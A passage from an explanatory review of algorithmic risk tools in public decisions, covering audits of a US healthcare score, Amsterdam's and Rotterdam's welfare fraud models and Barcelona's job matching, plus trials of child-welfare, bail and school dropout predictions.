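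The designs people prefer do not necessarily help them make better decisions. In the same puzzle experiment, participants rated a display of probabilities as clearer than written explanations or heat maps, but none of the three led to significantly higher accuracy than the AI's answer alone. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise preferred counterfactual explanations to two other kinds, including LIME. They reported better understanding, more trust and greater satisfaction, but these reports do not show that they would make better decisions.

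### Crowdworkers and vignettes

Most participants in these experiments were crowdworkers, people who complete short online tasks for pay. Schoeffer and colleagues offered a bonus of five pence for each correct answer, and Marusich and colleagues paid five dollars for about 20 minutes. These participants had no training in the task, would never meet the person they were judging and did not have to defend their decisions to a supervisor or a court. Mishra's participants judged cars, so their results are better evidence of how people treat advice in general than of how they make decisions that affect someone's life.

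Experts can have the same problems, as Jabbour's clinicians showed. But that trial used vignettes, or short written cases, in a web survey, and these leave out much of what a professional would use to catch a mistake. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* points out that a clinician at the bedside can see signs of distress, changes in the skin and unusual responses, which an invented case cannot reproduce. Similarly, a hotline screener hears the caller's voice and can ask another question. The paper also notes that some of its participants rushed through the questionnaire.

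Experimenters also tend to use many wrong predictions, because they need enough of them to study. The AI was wrong on 40% of the questions in Cohen's LSAT experiment and on 6 of the 14 biographies in Schoeffer's. People who see errors that often may become more suspicious than they would with a more reliable system. Mishra's participants never learned whether their decisions were right, while Marusich's found out after every case. Screeners, by contrast, may hear months later what happened to some families and never hear about others.

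## Audits of systems in use

Auditors directly investigate how a particular system treats the people it scores. Experiments can't show this, though they can show how people tend to respond to predictions.

### What auditors can and cannot see

Auditors work with a system's inputs, its scores and the outcomes recorded later. They rarely have access to all three, which limits what they can find.

| What the auditor has | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
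|---|---|---|
| A way to submit invented cases | Whether changing one fact, such as a name, changes the result | What happens to real people |
| Scores and outcomes for real people | Calibration and error rates for each group | Why the scores differ |
| The model and its training data | Which facts raise a score, and by how much | Whether the people it flags today deserve it |
| Records of the whole decision process | The stage at which a group drops out | The workings of any secret software used along the way |

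The cheapest way to audit a system in use is to test it with invented cases. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, suggest creating two online patient profiles that differ only in a detail related to ethnicity, such as the name, and comparing the treatments that health professionals recommend. They warn that few parts of a person's identity are as easy to change as a name, so such tests can underestimate discrimination.

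Even with full access, an auditor cannot tell what would have happened without the decision. If a county investigates a family and the child comes to no harm, the auditor cannot tell from the file whether the investigation protected the child or was unnecessary. Auditing the software alone also cannot show whether people would be better off without it. That requires examining the decisions staff made before they used it, which organisations seldom do.

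### A healthcare score that predicted cost

Many American health systems offer "high-risk care management" to patients with complicated illnesses, giving them dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained unusually full access to one of the most widely used, including its inputs, its scores, the quantity it was trained to predict and data on the patients' later health.

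The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, actual costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only for calibration on cost would have passed the algorithm.

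But the hospital wanted to find patients who needed care, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared the scores with health. Write R for the score, C for cost and H for the number of active chronic conditions. They found that

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, white], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white].

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, 26% more than the 3.8 among white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

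The two results fit together because the health system spent, on average, $1,801 less per year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that each condition leads to $2,000 of spending on a white patient and $1,600 on a Black patient. A correct prediction of $8,000 could then be for a white patient with four conditions or a Black patient with five. An algorithm that predicts cost more accurately reproduces the gap in spending more closely. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for the lower spending, including poor transport, jobs that leave little time for appointments, mistrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes to Black patients.

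To measure the effect on places in the programme, the researchers repeatedly replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The widely quoted 46.5% is an ideal, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which no algorithm could know in advance.

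A more practical test was to train new algorithms on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of those above the 97th percentile when the algorithm was trained to predict cost, and 26.7% when it was trained to predict chronic conditions. The patients selected by the second algorithm accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first. A hospital that mainly wants to save money might prefer the first algorithm, although Obermeyer and colleagues note that care management does not reduce costs overall and works mainly by preventing medical crises.

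They also checked whether doctors corrected the algorithm. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and the table compares those patients with the ones other rules would have chosen.

| How to fill the places | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
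| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Actual enrolment was almost the same as a random choice among patients with similar scores. Doctors had the patients' records and could have favoured the sicker ones, but enrolment also depended on other factors, such as which practice a patient attended. As in the experiments with biased models, adding a human decision did little to correct the error.

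According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the developer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. This reduction was measured on recorded data, so it does not establish that more Black patients have since received help.

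Obermeyer's team also released synthetic records generated from the originals, which let others repeat the audit. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) searched 48,784 of these records for smaller groups with errors, rather than choosing the groups beforehand. It identified five groups whose health the commercial score misjudged, and a new model trained on cost was also wrong for those groups. Because the records are synthetic, these results may not hold for the original patients.

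### Amsterdam's attempt to meet every demand

In 2019, Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model to help decide which applications for welfare benefits needed investigation. The city wanted it to be readable, fair and better than its caseworkers. It had good reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021.

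The fullest accounts come from journalists who received the model's code and test results from the city. One is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The other is a technical analysis by Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that has investigated similar systems across Europe.

An investigator can demand bank statements, summon an applicant to a meeting or visit their home, and payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find mistakes in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

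The city chose an explainable boosting machine, an additive model like the one that exposed the asthma error. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that might stand in for them, such as postcodes.

The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. The city had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants in practice. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation. If investigators had been quicker to find fault with migrants, the model could have learned to do the same.

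### Which kind of fairness, and how the city corrected the model

The journalists obtained the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
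| Base rate | 47% | 60% |

As with COMPAS, whether the system appears fair depends on which error rate is compared. A flag was slightly more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch, but a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong was far more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one.

The city decided to equalise the second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. Officials reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that each group should bear an equal part of that harm. This measure is also more practical than the false positive rate, because the city needs to know the truth only about the people it flagged, not about everyone else as well.

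The false positive share can nevertheless hide a difference that matters to innocent applicants. It equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group who have done nothing wrong:

false positive share = FPR × (1 − *p*).

If 13.7% of all applicants in each group were wrongly flagged, and the base rates stayed at 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, an innocent Dutch applicant would have a 26% chance of being flagged and an innocent non-Dutch applicant a 34% chance. The model could therefore have met the city's definition exactly while still flagging innocent non-Dutch applicants more often than innocent Dutch ones.

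Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely as those with Western ones, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, who wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

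To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. A standard method gives each case the weight

P(G) × P(Y) ÷ P(G and Y),

where G is the person's group and Y is the label. The invented figures below show the effect on 1,000 past investigations.

| Past investigations | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 270 | 1.13 | 306 |
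| Western, not worth investigating | 330 | 0.89 | 294 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 0.85 | 204 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 1.23 | 196 |

Before weighting, 45% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western cases were worth investigating. After weighting, the share was 51% in both groups, so the model is less likely to treat facts associated with nationality as signs of a faulty application. Amsterdam adjusted its four weights in the same directions.

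It appeared to work. The model wrongly flagged people with Western and non-Western nationalities about equally, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the public Algorithm Register, the city said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The correction widened disparities that the city's chosen measure did not capture. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap also grew. The city had not looked at parents in its bias analysis. A more accurate model can sometimes narrow more than one gap, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed.

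### The objections of welfare recipients

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the plan. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent people on welfare, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021 and did not approve it.

The council's comments led the city to use fewer facts and to leave out age. But the council remained opposed after two more meetings, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. Open Research Amsterdam, a website about research in the city, mentions the council's "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm, but not that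 the council wanted no algorithm at all.

If 3% of applications are fraudulent, a model that found 60% of them and wrongly flagged only 10% of the others would still be wrong in 84% of its flags. The city could reply that it was looking for serious mistakes as well as fraud, and that caseworkers were already sending too many innocent people to investigators. The council mainly objected to profiling people who ask for help, which greater accuracy could not resolve. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported the plan because its members feared another scandal.

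Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, raised the more technical objection that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to migrant women, for example. Correcting that could leave it unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes, and fairness would be harder to check for each smaller group.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, this time with real consequences. The bias changed direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, instead of fewer, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The published accounts disagree on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications in parallel, so the comparison with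 caseworkers is less certain than the other findings.

The system probably flagged too many applicants because, as Lighthouse Reports suspects, its threshold was too low for a population in which cases worth investigating were much rarer than in the training data. This difference in base rates is a prior probability shift. Suppose the scores were calibrated on training data with a base rate of 50%, the true rate among applicants was 7% and nothing else differed. The odds for each applicant would then be too high by a factor of about 13, and a score of 56% would mean a risk of only about 9%. The city could have fixed the excess of flags by raising the threshold.

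The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The applicants may have differed from those in the earlier data, the correction may have gone too far, or the reversal may be due to chance, which is possible in a pilot of this size. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. If both groups were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six. With rates of 30% and 36.6%, a gap at least as large as the one between them would appear only about one time in 200.

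De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about another year to test and improve it. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he had stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown enormous bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

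De Zwart thinks the method itself failed, because the city used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still went ahead with a fundamentally bad idea. In his view, past data cannot justify suspicion of a particular citizen. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said her group had opposed the pilot partly because the computer system might discriminate.

One can also read the case as a partial success for the safeguards. The city tested its model on a limited number of people, measured the results honestly, stopped when they were bad and let journalists examine the evidence. Few of the organisations behind earlier scandals had done any of this. The safeguards that worked were the measurements during the pilot and an official's willingness to cancel it. The bias test, outside reviews and impact assessments before launch had not stopped the model, so some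 applicants were investigated needlessly.

Stopping the pilot returned welfare applications to caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, was uneasy that the city treated going back to caseworkers as if it were not a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. De Zwart proposed using an algorithm instead to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied.

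### Rotterdam's model from the inside

Rotterdam had used a welfare fraud model since 2017 with much less care. The consulting firm Accenture built it, and the city trained it on 12,707 earlier investigations, according to PS News (2023). It scored each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, using inputs that included their mental health history, their relationships and the languages they spoke. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

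Rotterdam paused the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors criticised it. According to an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website, the auditors found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results.

Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED later obtained the training data, the model file and the code, which let them reconstruct the system and test how it produced its scores. They found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher quoted in Lighthouse Reports (2023), described the model as essentially "random guessing".

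This kind of access lets auditors run tests themselves, which the journalists in Amsterdam could only partly do. Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests and returned totals for each group. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. But Amsterdam's data included the outcomes of a live pilot, which a model file does not contain. Ideally, an auditor would have both the model file and outcomes from live use.

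Both kinds of access depend heavily on the organisation's goodwill or on luck. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that Rotterdam officials sent the reporters key information by accident.

### Looking beyond the model in Barcelona

A biased model is only one way a system can disadvantage people. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the whole process that Barcelona's public employment agency uses to put forward candidates for jobs. An analyst at the agency turns an employer's requirements into search terms, a commercial platform called TalentClue returns matching profiles, and the analyst chooses a shortlist. The data covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between 2017 and 2022.

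The audit's main measure was the disparate impact ratio:

selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most successful group.

American regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. Men and women had statistically indistinguishable outcomes over the whole dataset, so an audit of the overall figures alone would have missed the gaps within subgroups. For jobs in the middle salary band, the ratio for women on shortlists was 0.786, and for women aged 46 to 55 it was 0.77. For non-binary candidates it was 0.295, though there were only 285 of them. The data included no candidates aged 55 and over, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's labour force.

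The audit could not establish who or what caused these gaps. TalentClue did not disclose how it matches and ranks candidates, even to the agency that uses it. Nobody recorded the profiles that a search left out, or the analysts' reasons for choosing one candidate over another. The data also did not include candidates' skills or work experience, so some of the gaps might reflect differences in qualifications.

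*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a Latin American country's model for finding children who need support. The model rated children with national citizenship as high-risk at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children. Because a flag was meant to bring help, this gap put foreign children at a disadvantage, whereas in a fraud system it would look like bias against citizens. The model was worst at finding migrant children, the group most likely to be in danger. Many of them had no national identification number, so they were probably underrepresented in the data.

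Compulsory audits are not necessarily this thorough. New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, but the law covers only the tool, not the hiring process around it. Galdón-Clavell cites a finding by Wright and colleagues that only 5% of the employers covered had published an audit. Of the published audits, 96% reported passing results. Employers with worse results may have kept them private.

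### Fairness measured before launch

A fairness test before launch can mislead even when it is calculated correctly. More testing of the healthcare algorithm against cost would only have confirmed that it was calibrated, because the fault was in using cost as the target. In Amsterdam, by contrast, the corrected model met the chosen standard on earlier cases but failed it on later ones. Researchers found the same failure when they moved medical models between hospitals, but in Amsterdam the city and the task had stayed the same.

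An audit's result can also go out of date while a system is in use. In Barcelona, the gap between men and women in shortlisting narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so a single audit's result would have depended on the year it was done. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that one can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred.

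A system can be tested on real cases before it affects anyone. Amsterdam did this with its first model, running it on real applications and rechecking the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. It could have done the same with the corrected model, on new applications, until it had enough cases to tell a real gap from chance. Such a trial would probably have revealed the excess of flags and might have revealed the reversed bias. It could not have shown how caseworkers would act on the flags, because that requires them to use the system.

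## What happened when predictions reached caseworkers, judges and schools

An audit cannot establish whether people fare better because of a prediction, so researchers compare similar decisions made with and without it. In a randomised trial, chance determines which cases get the prediction. If an agency has already introduced its software for every case, researchers can only compare the periods before and after, and try to allow for anything else that changed.

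After a county buys a prediction tool, it may investigate different families without making any child safer. A change in decisions is therefore weaker evidence of benefit than a change in what happens to people.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016, is the most closely studied child-welfare tool. State law requires an investigation of every report of abuse, so the tool matters only for reports that screeners can choose whether to investigate, such as those of neglect, truancy or drug use by parents. It uses county records about everyone named in a report, including their past contact with child welfare services, courts and jails, to calculate a score from 1 to 20.

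The tool's first version contained two models, both of which looked two years ahead. One predicted whether someone would report the child again if the county did not investigate, and the other predicted whether the child would go into foster care if it did. Screeners saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the report. If a child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the screen labelled the investigation "mandatory", but a supervisor could overrule it. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool now estimates the chance of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years.

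In the first version of the tool, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so some families got the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault as an accidental experiment. It compared the scores that screeners saw with recalculated ones, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

Screeners paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but their choice of reports changed. Among reports that qualified for the mandatory label under the recalculated scores, they investigated 71%, up from 58%.

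They were less likely to follow the tool when it was wrong, though. They investigated 66% of the reports labelled mandatory, but 57% of those given that label by mistake. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, and for 15% of the others.

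The screeners did better than the clinicians in the experiment with biased X-ray predictions, who mostly failed to resist the model's mistakes. The screeners had an advantage because they had heard about the call and could look up the correct records themselves. They may not have noticed that a score was wrong, since judging each family on the usual information would have led them to depart from the faulty scores anyway. Correct records would help less against a model that had learned a false pattern from them, as the pneumonia networks did.

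The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had screened without the tool before it was introduced. An agency could therefore lose some of its protection against faulty scores as its experienced staff leave.

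### The racial gap with and without workers

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' actual decisions with what would have happened if Allegheny County had let the tool decide alone. It assumed that the county would then have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. Shortly before publication, the county told the researchers that its own analysis used a different dataset and different exclusions. The *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations with the county's data. The table shows the share of Black and white children investigated under each approach, and the gap in percentage points.

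| | Original data | Gap | County's corrected data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% and 41.2% | 11.3 | 50.5% and 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% and 52.8% | 9.0 | 50.2% and 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 71.0% and 51.0% | 20.0 | 67.9% and 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, "mandatory" label only | 36.9% and 22.5% | 14.4 | 32.5% and 20.8% | 11.7 |

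The main finding still holds, because the tool alone would have produced a much larger gap than workers did. The comparison is less even in the corrected data, since the tool would have investigated about 59% of these children at a threshold of 15, while workers investigated about 47%. But the last row shows that even a rule that investigates far fewer children than workers did would produce a larger gap than theirs.

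After a correction to the data reversed the result, Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about whether the tool alone or the workers were more accurate. The tool was right more often in the original data, by 51.0% to 46.5%, but the workers were in the corrected data, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Decision dependency makes the question hard to settle even with correct data.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) calls Cheng and colleagues' comparison "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to work without people. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool, and their point about the county's policy is fair. But Cheng and colleagues were responding to critics who feared that a county short of money might one day automate these decisions, and the comparison's result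 is a reason not to automate them.

To judge the actual policy, one has to compare the first two rows of the table. In the corrected data the gap hardly changed, from 7.8 points to 7.1. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a larger improvement in 79,725 reports made between 2010 and September 2019. They measured

change in gap = (Black after − Black before) − (white after − white before),

where each term is the share of reports that screeners chose to investigate. The gap had been about 11 points, and it fell by 3.3. The gap in the share of reports followed by a child's removal within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

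This method assumes that the two groups' rates would have moved in parallel without the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues found similar trends before 2016, which supports the assumption. For removals, they could also check their result against abuse reports, which the county always investigates, and they got a similar result. The estimate of 3.3 points may differ from the 0.7 in Stapleton's figures because Rittenhouse's study covers more years and counts reports instead of children. Most of the improvement came from the highest-scoring reports, where the tool sets investigation as the default and screeners have less discretion.

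Allegheny County has paid for two evaluations of its child welfare screening tool. *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) explains that the county decided against a randomised trial mainly for practical reasons. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of the first evaluation, the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations but may have widened the racial gap in accuracy.

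The second evaluation, which Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises, compared the 17 months from October 2019 with a period before the tool. Once the tool was in use, screeners investigated fewer low-risk and more high-risk children, and removals and repeat reports fell. Investigators opened 20% fewer cases after neglect reports, but they also opened 18.4% fewer after abuse reports, which the tool did not affect. The county attributes this decline to other policy changes, and the later period also included the start of the pandemic. Removals also fell after abuse reports. This fall was smaller and, unlike the fall after neglect reports, not statistically significant, but that does not establish that the two falls differ. The summary therefore credits the results to the tool "and surrounding policy and practice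 changes".

The dispute over race has continued outside the journals. HRDAG, a group that analyses human rights data, says the tool is biased in *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023). Stapleton told AP that the county was making strong and misleading statements about accuracy and disparity. AP also reported that families are not allowed to know their scores, so they can never be sure how the tool affected them.

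### Two trials in Colorado

Two Colorado counties ran the kind of trial that Allegheny decided against, both with tools from the same developers. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the larger trial, which covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. In that county, teams of about five social workers meet each morning to discuss new reports. When someone first reported a family, a computer randomly determined whether the team could see the tool's score, and the same assignment applied to any later reports about that family.

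The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records. These records depend less on the county's decisions than removals do, so they are much better evidence of whether children were safer. Children whose teams could see a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries and were 0.05 standard deviations lower on an index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment. The teams still investigated about 30% of reports.

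Teams with the tool investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. They did not investigate more of the high-scoring children, so the improvement did not come from following the score more closely. The tool used only past records, while the teams also knew what the caller had just reported. Grimon and Mills think that a quick summary of a family's history let the teams concentrate on what had changed, and their analysis of the teams' notes suggests that discussions shifted towards those changes.

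The teams could also consider whether an investigation would help, which a risk score does not measure. Suppose an investigation would reduce one child's risk of harm from 60% to 55% and another's from 30% to 10%. The score ranks the first child higher, but investigating the second would prevent four times as much expected harm.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a prediction about families can help them, though it comes from one trial. The result for the index is only just statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to just below zero. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance but not the way of combining them. They also found a 60% drop in the number of children with the worst scores on the index, but this analysis was not part of the registered plan either.

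The trial provides less evidence about race, because only about 4% of the children were Black. Differences in harm between groups roughly halved, but Grimon and Mills note that these estimates are not significant at conventional thresholds. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services had cited an earlier version of the study for a statistically significant 56% reduction in hospitalisation disparities, a stronger claim than the current version supports.

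The other trial took place in Douglas County. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed recordings of meetings about 207 reports, some of which came with a score. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the tool relied too heavily on the past and took no account of the family's situation. They changed a decision because of a high score in only two cases.

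According to Grimon and Mills, the full Douglas County trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but it was too small to detect effects on children. It also assigned the tool to teams by the day, so a family reported twice could have a score for one report but not the other.

The transcripts do not necessarily contradict the larger trial. If a score mainly directs a team's attention to certain facts, few people will say that it changed their minds. But nobody has yet replicated the fall in injuries elsewhere, so chance could still explain part of it.

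### Bail in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment gives judges scores for the risk that a person awaiting trial will miss a court date or commit a new crime, based on their age and criminal history. It also includes an indicator for violence. A matrix then turns the results into a recommendation. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains that local officials design this matrix, so the same defendant can receive different recommendations in different places.

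*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a 30-month test of the assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019. Court employees numbered cases in the order they arrived and gave the judge a printout of the assessment for even-numbered cases. In every case the judge also had a police officer's account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family. The judge mainly chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which lets people go home on a promise to return.

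The printout had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. It could still have improved a few decisions, but we can't observe how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond (the selective labels problem).

The trial team found a way round this problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Because of the random assignment, the number of people who would behave well on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups. In each group,

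needless cash bail = people who would behave well − people released who did behave well.

The first number on the right is unknown, but it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's figures from the other's. They can therefore calculate the difference in mistakes between the groups without knowing either group's total. An invented example shows how.

| Per 1,000 defendants | Without the assessment | With the assessment |
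|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, behaved well | 560 | 580 |
| Signature bond, missed court or committed a crime | 140 | 150 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 270 |

With the assessment, the judge released 20 more people who behaved well, so 20 fewer people must have been given cash bail needlessly. The judge also released 10 more people who did not behave well. Total mistakes therefore fell by 10, if both kinds count equally.

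In the real data, the recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. Following them automatically would generally have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judge, whether or not the judge saw the printout. It would also have imposed needless cash bail more often on non-white defendants than on white ones.

Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge. That judge saw cases with and without printouts, and might have applied lessons from the printouts to defendants who had none, which would make the assessment's effect look smaller than it was. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges on the Dane County data to examine how such responses can distort a trial's estimates. The trial's result also depends on the county's matrix. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*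 (2021), the trial team used the same data to look for better scoring and recommendation rules that would be just as easy to read.

### Why large simulated gains are hard to reach

Hopes for prediction in bail decisions had been much higher. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on several hundred thousand New York City defendants and simulated a policy of releasing those with the lowest predicted risk. The policy would have reduced failures to appear in court by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more failures to appear. The researchers could not observe whether jailed defendants would have appeared in court if released, so they relied on similar defendants having come before lenient and strict judges more or less by chance.

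In that simulation a complex model replaced the judges, while in the Dane County trial a judge received advice from a much simpler model and was free to ignore it. The simulation therefore estimates what a good model could achieve if everyone followed it. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise studies of real bail reforms that found no effect on jailing, or a much smaller reduction than reformers had hoped, largely because judges differed widely in how far they followed the tools.

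Some of these departures have a good reason. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia, where judges receive risk scores when they sentence people for certain crimes. Defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and defendants with lower scores got shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, even though youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. Courts have long shown young people mercy because they consider them less to blame. A simulation that counts this leniency as a prediction error will overstate how much judges would gain from better predictions.

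Other departures from the recommendations are harder to defend. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe Albright's study of bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in jailing grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges' discretion increased the racial gap in Kentucky, although workers' discretion had reduced it in Allegheny County, so keeping a person in charge does not guarantee fairer decisions.

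### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin gives its schools a prediction of which pupils are unlikely to graduate on time. Perdomo, Britton, Hardt and Abebe (2023) evaluated this Dropout Early Warning System in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using almost ten years of data. The system ranked pupils well by risk, but the researchers could not establish that it helped the pupils.

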